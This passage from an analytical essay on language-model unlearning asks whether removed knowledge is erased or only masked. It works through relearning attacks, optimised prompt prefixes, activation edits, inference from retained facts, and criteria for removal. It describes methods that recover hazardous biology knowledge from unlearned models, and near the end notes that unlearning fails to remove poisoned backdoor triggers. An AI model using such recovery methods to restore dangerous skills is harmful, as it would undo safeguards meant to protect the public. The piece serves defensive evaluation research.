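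In response to this objection, Yoon, Jun and No accept that a retrained model may still give the unwanted answers. They argue that the model learned those answers from data it is allowed to use, so a correctly unlearned model should be able to give them too. A developer who wants the model not to answer at all has a different aim, which should have its own name and test.

The reply is consistent, and it is right for a copyright claim, which depends on which copy the model learned from. A virologist is warning about what the model can do, whichever paper it learned from. For dangerous skills, then, matching a retrained model is useful only if that model lacks the skill. A tester has to check that directly, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they attacked their filtered models with prompts, changes to activations and fine-tuning.

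## What the cases show: when success counts, and which criterion of removal holds up

When an unlearned model starts answering again, it has either regained access to something it kept or acquired something new. Researchers have tried to rule out the second possibility in several ways, with varying success. Taken together, their experiments suggest four requirements. A success after an intervention, such as a new prompt, further training or an edit to the activations, is good evidence that a capability remained if:

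1. the intervention didn't supply the capability;
2. a reference model, which never learned the material, fails under the same intervention;
3. guessing can't account for the success;
4. the model didn't rebuild the answer from knowledge it was allowed to keep.

### Answers that come with the test

A key assumption of the relearning attacks in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) is that the new training text gives no direct information about the test questions. Anyone can check this for school mathematics, but it is harder to check for a computer-optimised string of characters because it usually reads as gibberish.

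Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, calculated how much such a string could hold. Łucki and colleagues had used 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, which can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

The answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so the answers to 55% of 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits. The string was therefore long enough to contain the answers it seemed to recover.

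The prompt is very unlikely to have contained the answers, because Łucki and colleagues optimised it on fewer than ten questions, which couldn't have supplied the answers to hundreds of others. But the calculation would be a serious objection to any test in which researchers optimised the prompt on all the test questions.

One measure of memorisation limits how much the prompt can supply. The adversarial compression ratio is

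$$\text{ACR} = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where $|y|$ is the length of a text in tokens and $|x^*|$ is the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly. If a 10-token prompt produces a 40-token sentence, the ratio is 4, and the prompt was too short to spell the sentence out. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the ratio for Harry Potter material was the same before and after Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning. A high ratio is weaker evidence when the text is a cliché, which any model might complete from a few words.

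### What an ignorant model would score

An intervention can raise a model's test score without supplying any of the test's answers. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU's invented authors existed. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors and tested it on questions about others. Its accuracy on the test questions rose significantly, even though facts about one invented person shouldn't help with another.

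Earlier controls on invented people gave different results. A model that had never learned about ten of TOFU's invented authors produced none of their names after fine-tuning, and the accuracy of one that had never learned the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's dataset stayed close to chance. The questions probably explain the difference. A program chose the birth years at random and the name test wasn't multiple choice, whereas a model may be able to learn what the wrong options in a generated quiz tend to look like. The result of a control on one version of a dataset therefore may not hold for another.

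Optimised prompts can have a similar effect. Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on WMDP's biosecurity questions until it overfitted to them, then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that copy. When they put the prefix before the questions given to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix injected knowledge, although it may only have helped the model use what it knew or choose between options. The original model had not undergone unlearning, so a 14-point gain from such a prefix doesn't show that unlearning had only masked a skill.

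### Letters, texts and luck

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a capability by a model's probability of solving a task. If the probability is above a chosen threshold $\delta$, the model can do the task reliably. If it is practically zero, the task is out of reach. If it is in between, a success may be a lucky guess. Random guessing on a four-option quiz is right 25% of the time, so the threshold has to be well above that, and higher still if the options contain clues.

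Feng and colleagues also found that whether a recovery appears can depend on the scoring rule. An optimised prefix like Łucki and colleagues' nearly restored the original accuracy when answers were scored by letter, but helped little when they were scored by text. This weakens the best evidence that a prompt alone can restore an RMU model's biology knowledge, because the prefix may have mostly repaired the model's handling of answer letters.

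The evidence from editing activations is stronger on this point. Shone and Dunlap scored the text of each answer, and for two methods, removing one direction still raised the correct answer to first place on most questions.

### Forgetting that Ron and Ginny are siblings

A model may also infer an answer it no longer stores. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retains the fact that Arthur is the father of both. It can infer the missing fact, at least if it can reason before answering. A correct answer reached this way isn't evidence that the lost fact is still stored, because a model never trained on that fact could draw the same inference.

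Wang and colleagues see these inferences as a failure of unlearning and try to prevent them. Their method first searches for chains of facts that support the one to be removed. It treats each fact as a link between two people or things, weighted by how confident the model is of it, and finds the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain. Suppose the model has these confidences:

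| Link | Ron | Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Child of Arthur | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Child of Molly | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Two chains connect Ginny to Ron, one through each parent. The minimum cut removes both of Ginny's links to her parents, for a total weight of 0.80 + 0.70 = 1.50. To forget that Ginny is Ron's sister, the model also has to forget who her parents are.

They tested the method on the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting chains. A chain scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any fact in it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the relative fall in confidence in its least certain fact. The results below are for NPO. The last two columns show the share of answers about neighbouring facts that stayed the same and the score on a reasoning test.

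| Model and what it had to forget | Chains broken or weakened | Neighbouring answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, the 100 facts only | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, all supporting facts too | 0.965 | 0.647 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, the cheapest cut | 0.926 | 0.777 | 0.882 |
| Gemma4-31B, the 100 facts only | 0.568 | 0.897 | 0.746 |
| Gemma4-31B, all supporting facts too | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
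| Gemma4-31B, the cheapest cut | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.712 |

Removing every supporting fact from Gemma broke the model, so its perfect score means little. On Qwen, unlearning the 100 facts alone broke or weakened most of the chains, which shows how much unlearning affects facts it was not meant to remove. Much of the cut's advantage on Qwen also came from having more training examples. When Wang and colleagues gave ordinary NPO as many examples as the cut used, its score rose to 0.893, closing about three quarters of the gap to the cut's 0.926.

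The score measures whether a model retains the supporting facts, not whether it combines them to give the forbidden answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often models rebuild what they have lost. To find out whether a particular answer was recalled or rebuilt, a tester could compare the model with a reference model that has the same permitted facts. If no such model exists, asking for an immediate answer without written reasoning makes rebuilding less likely but doesn't rule it out.

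### Skills that grow back from permitted ones

If A and B together imply C, a developer can stop a model from deriving C in only a few ways. One is to remove A or B, which the model may need for other purposes. Another is to damage its ability to reason, which would make it nearly useless. The developer could also try to teach it to reason normally except when it combines A with B, but neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so an exception that narrow would probably be easy to get around.

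This problem is worse for skills because so many are dual-use. Writing secure code requires understanding how attackers exploit insecure code. A doctor's knowledge of which drugs are dangerous together could also help a poisoner. A model that keeps the permitted half of such a skill may not need any hidden remnant of the other half to recover it. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) lists both dual-use knowledge and the ability to combine what a model has learned among the field's open problems.

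The argument is weaker for arbitrary facts, such as an invented person's birth year, which nobody can derive from anything else. Some broad subjects can also be partly separated from related ones. Rathi and Radford's filtered models lost most of their medical knowledge but kept much of their biology. Derivations with several steps can also fail at any step. If a model gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, it gets all five right only 59% of the time, though such errors are less of an obstacle for models that can check their own work.

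### What repeated failure can support

Failure to recover a capability is harder to interpret than success. A genuine recovery proves that the capability was there, but after any number of failed attempts, the next prompt might still work. Failures can still be good evidence of absence if the tests would probably have found the capability had it been there.

Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that some knowledge is masked or erased. Her test revives masked knowledge 80% of the time, and it gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the knowledge is gone. If the test revives nothing, the chance that the knowledge is only masked falls from 50% to

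$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

If she follows it with an independent test that revives masked knowledge 90% of the time, with the same rate of false alarms, a second failure lowers the chance that the knowledge is only masked to about 2%. A second test that fails whenever the first does would leave that chance at 17%. Twenty rewordings of a question may be little better than one test if a block on the whole subject defeats them all. Combining different interventions, such as a jailbreak, training on held-out facts and an edit to the activations, is more informative.

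A tester can estimate the 80% by running the same test on models whose knowledge is certainly masked, as Deeb and Roger did when they froze the half of a model that held the birthdays. The estimate applies only to the kinds of mask she tried, so it wouldn't cover a model that answers only when given a secret password.

### What counts as a model's trying

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis of ability to machine learning models. On their account, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. They say a model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, and they don't assume that the model has intentions.

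They suggest testing this from the model's behaviour alone. Suppose a model answers 57 when a user asks for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model could also give the right answer without adding. One told to reply 57 to everything would fail the first check, and one told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 would fail the second.

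The full definition also includes background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the way the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. A model has the capability if, under some set of these conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A tester therefore asks the model many questions under several conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts, and counts the successes among the rest.

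This explains some cases well. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a chatbot on human ratings usually leaves its ability to write hate speech intact and makes it try less often. They say that a perfect filter on a chatbot's outputs would mask the ability, so the model would keep it in general but be unable to use it in that product.

They don't apply the analysis to unlearned models, but it fairly clearly implies that the ELM model has kept much of the capability. The model succeeds under some conditions, answering many biology questions when irrelevant Hindi text comes first.

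RMU is a harder case. If the noise is so strong that the model's answers no longer depend on the question, they aren't attempts, and the tester has to discard them. If no prompt produces an attempt, the tester has nothing to count. A conditional about what happens whenever the model tries is then true by default, if read literally, and the model would have the capability however little it knew. Harding and Sharadin partly anticipate this problem. They warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries to answer only a narrow range of questions, and suggest that testers may then need to examine its internal states.

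### Objections to the conditional

In Lehrer's example, a man would take a red sweet if he chose to, but he can't choose to. Harding and Sharadin see that a perfectly trained chatbot would raise the same problem. If no prompt could make it try to write hate speech, most people would say that training had removed the ability, but it might still be true that the chatbot would succeed if it tried.

They consider borrowing Mandelkern and colleagues' answer for people, which requires some action to be practically available. For a language model, they would measure availability by the probability of the outputs that carry out the action. This gives the intuitive verdict on the chatbot, but it makes the analysis less useful for detecting masks. A mask that lowered these probabilities far enough under every prompt would, by definition, remove the ability, even if the knowledge remained in the weights.

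Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test for trying also has limits. It may not be possible to tell from behaviour what best explains an output. For a very specific capability, almost any change to the question may be relevant, which would leave no irrelevant change to check against. This could make the test hard to apply to unlearning, where developers often want to remove a single fact.

They also identify a model by its weights and design, so fine-tuning produces a different model with its own capabilities. The new model's success is only indirect evidence about the model before fine-tuning, and the evidence is stronger when the fine-tuning took little compute compared with the original training. Most of the recoveries in this field are indirect evidence of this kind.

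### Five criteria and ten cases

A developer could call a capability removed when:

- the model fails ordinary tests;
- it fails under every prompt;
- it relearns the capability with no savings over a reference model;
- it keeps no causal basis for the capability;
- it is equivalent to a model retrained without the material.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* sets a target close to failure under every prompt, since it requires a loss of knowledge that an adversary can't get around. "Causal basis" is Lewis's term, which he used in writing about glasses. For a model, it has to mean whatever in the weights supports the capability beyond what a comparable model would have without the material. Every competent model keeps some of what virology requires, such as a command of English, but nobody would say that it had therefore kept its skill in virology.

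| Case | Ordinary tests | Every prompt | Savings | Causal basis | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter model | Removed | Kept | Not tested | Probably kept | Not tested |
| RMU, Zephyr-7B, biology | Removed | Disputed | Not tested | Kept | Not tested |
| ELM, Zephyr-7B, biology | Removed | Kept | Not tested | Kept | Not tested |
| TAR, Llama-3-8B, biology | Removed | No success in short tests | Not tested | Probably kept | Not tested |
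| Gradient difference, invented birthdays | Removed | Not tested | Not tested | Probably removed | Not tested |
| Mathematics detector, Llama-3-70B | Mostly removed | Partly kept | Kept, by design | Kept, by design | Not equivalent, by design |
| Once-bilingual student, Korean | Removed | Not tested | Kept | Probably kept | Equivalent in outputs, not in relearning |
| Student from random weights, Korean | Removed | Not tested | Removed | Probably removed | Close to equivalent |
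| SGTM, biology | Removed | Not tested | Removed | Probably removed | Knows less than a retrained model |
| Model trained on filtered text, biology | Kept | Fails unless the prompt supplies the facts | Is the reference | Never there | Is the retrained model |

The entries under "causal basis" are inferences from the experiments, because nobody has observed the basis directly. "By design" means the verdict follows from how the method works. Under "every prompt", any entry other than "kept" covers only the prompts that somebody tried. For the small models, "ordinary tests" means how well they predict text.

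Ordinary tests are the worst criterion of removal. They produce the same result for the mathematics detector, which leaves every weight unchanged, as for a student that never inherited the skill. They can also make a model appear to have knowledge it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored well above 25% on WMDP, although they had never had the knowledge.

Requiring failure under every prompt catches shallow masks such as ELM's, but it can't detect a mask that no prompt gets through. This criterion also needs a rule against prompts that contain the answer. Otherwise, the filtered models would count as having the knowledge when they were only reading it from an abstract in the prompt.

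A comparison of savings avoids both problems and works for skills, though it can mislead when a model is damaged or when its developers trained it to resist retraining. The result also depends on seemingly minor choices, such as the format of the new training data. Feng and colleagues found that unlearned models usually needed fewer samples to recover when that format matched the unlearning data, such as quiz questions or full papers. A tester who tried only one format could underestimate the savings, so it is safer to try several on both the unlearned model and the reference model and compare the fastest result for each.

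When people say that unlearning only hid a skill, they usually mean that the model retained the skill's causal basis. This criterion matches intuition on every case in the table, but partly because we use the other tests to fill in its column. It works best as the definition of the difference between erasing and masking, with savings and held-out facts as evidence of whether the causal basis remains.

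Equivalence to retraining is a slightly different test. Under it, SGTM's thoroughness counts as an error, and whether the once-bilingual student passes depends on whether the comparison includes relearning. The last column is nearly empty for the full-sized models because retraining them costs too much. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), evaluations therefore rely on substitutes that don't verify whether internal representations are gone.

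### Almost every network could learn Korean

Counting a skill as gone only if no amount of fine-tuning can bring it back is too strict. Almost no skill would ever count as gone, because with unlimited training, nearly every sufficiently large network can learn nearly every skill that networks can learn. A network with random weights can learn Korean if it is trained on enough Korean, and so can a model that has only ever read English. This criterion would treat both as having the skill before that training.

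This standard ignores the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's distinction between a competence and a potentiality. "She can understand French" describes a competence, while "She can understand French provided she takes classes" describes a potentiality. Aristotle makes the same point about people with his example of a newborn, and Vetter does so with iterated potentialities. Unlimited fine-tuning tests whether a network has the potentiality, which an unlearned model shares with models that never had the skill.

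A fixed limit of, say, 500 training steps helps only partly, because a model may learn a simple skill from nothing in 50 steps and need 5,000 to recover a hard one. A better measure is how much training recovery takes compared with learning the skill for the first time. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the compute needed to bring out a capability by fine-tuning could measure how difficult it is to elicit. The compute a reference model needs for the same skill shows how much of that is ordinary learning.

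### Removal by degrees

Removal can be partial in more than one way. A model may forget 80 of 100 facts and keep the other 20 perfectly. It may instead keep a faint trace of all 100, as Ebbinghaus did of material he had repeated too few times, and recall each one only occasionally.

A model that only occasionally gets a task right can still be very useful to someone who can recognise a right answer. If a model solves a task 2% of the time and a user runs it 200 times, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. A programmer who can run each attempt will find the one that works. Someone who asks for a fact and can't check it has no way to pick out the right answer, unless it comes up more often than any wrong one. The threshold in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* should therefore depend on the task. A developer might reasonably set it much lower for exploits than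 for facts about viruses.

How much knowledge remains is also separate from how hard it is to reach. Suppose one model has all its knowledge behind a strong block, and another has a tenth of its knowledge and no block. Both might need 300 steps to recover, so relearning time alone would not distinguish them. But if somebody finds a faster way through the block, the first model's knowledge may return all at once, while the second model would still have to learn most of what it lacks.

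Erasure and masking are both matters of degree. Erasure can be measured, for example, by the share of a skill's support that a method removes, and masking by how hard the block is to get past. Lee and colleagues' partly damaged copies probably differed mainly in how much support was removed, while TAR seems to have mainly changed how hard the block was to get past. A single percentage for "unlearning success" combines the two measures.

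### Public weights, restricted access and legal deletion

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it hardly matters that the model fails when prompted. The useful comparison is with a model that never learned the material, because an attacker could start from that model instead. If the published model gives the attacker no head start over it, publishing the weights adds little danger from that skill. A block that takes a lot of compute to defeat may still be worth having, but only until someone finds a way past it that takes less.

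If a model derives a hazardous answer from permitted knowledge, that isn't evidence of masking, but the answer helps an attacker as much as one the model remembers. A developer who wants to prevent misuse therefore has to test both whether any old knowledge is left and what the model can work out with reasoning and reference material.

A company that keeps its model's weights private can accept masking a skill instead of erasing it. Harding and Sharadin's account of a deployed product fits this case because it varies only what the user can change, which means prompts for most services and also fine-tuning for some. Complete erasure would defeat the purpose of removable modules like those of Roland and colleagues, which keep the knowledge available to approved users.

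Legal deletion is different because the complaint concerns particular data. Feng and colleagues list laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California that give people a right to request the deletion of their personal data. Courts and regulators must decide whether those laws require a company to match a retrained model. But equivalence to retraining fits the complaint better than the other criteria, because it compares the model with one trained without that data.

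This standard does not always require the model to withhold the information, since a retrained model might still learn a person's address from a document that the company is allowed to use. Yoon, Jun and No note that a retrained model may also give partly correct answers, so a developer who pushes the score for matching the old answers to zero moves away from the standard.

Removal can also require more than stopping the model from repeating its training data. Yoon, Jun and No give the example of poisoned data, which an attacker adds to the training set to make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. The model may learn this behaviour without ever repeating the poisoned text. They cite experiments in which unlearning the poisoned examples often failed to remove the behaviour, although a model retrained without them wouldn't have it. A test that only checked whether the model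 reproduced the poisoned examples would have missed this failure.
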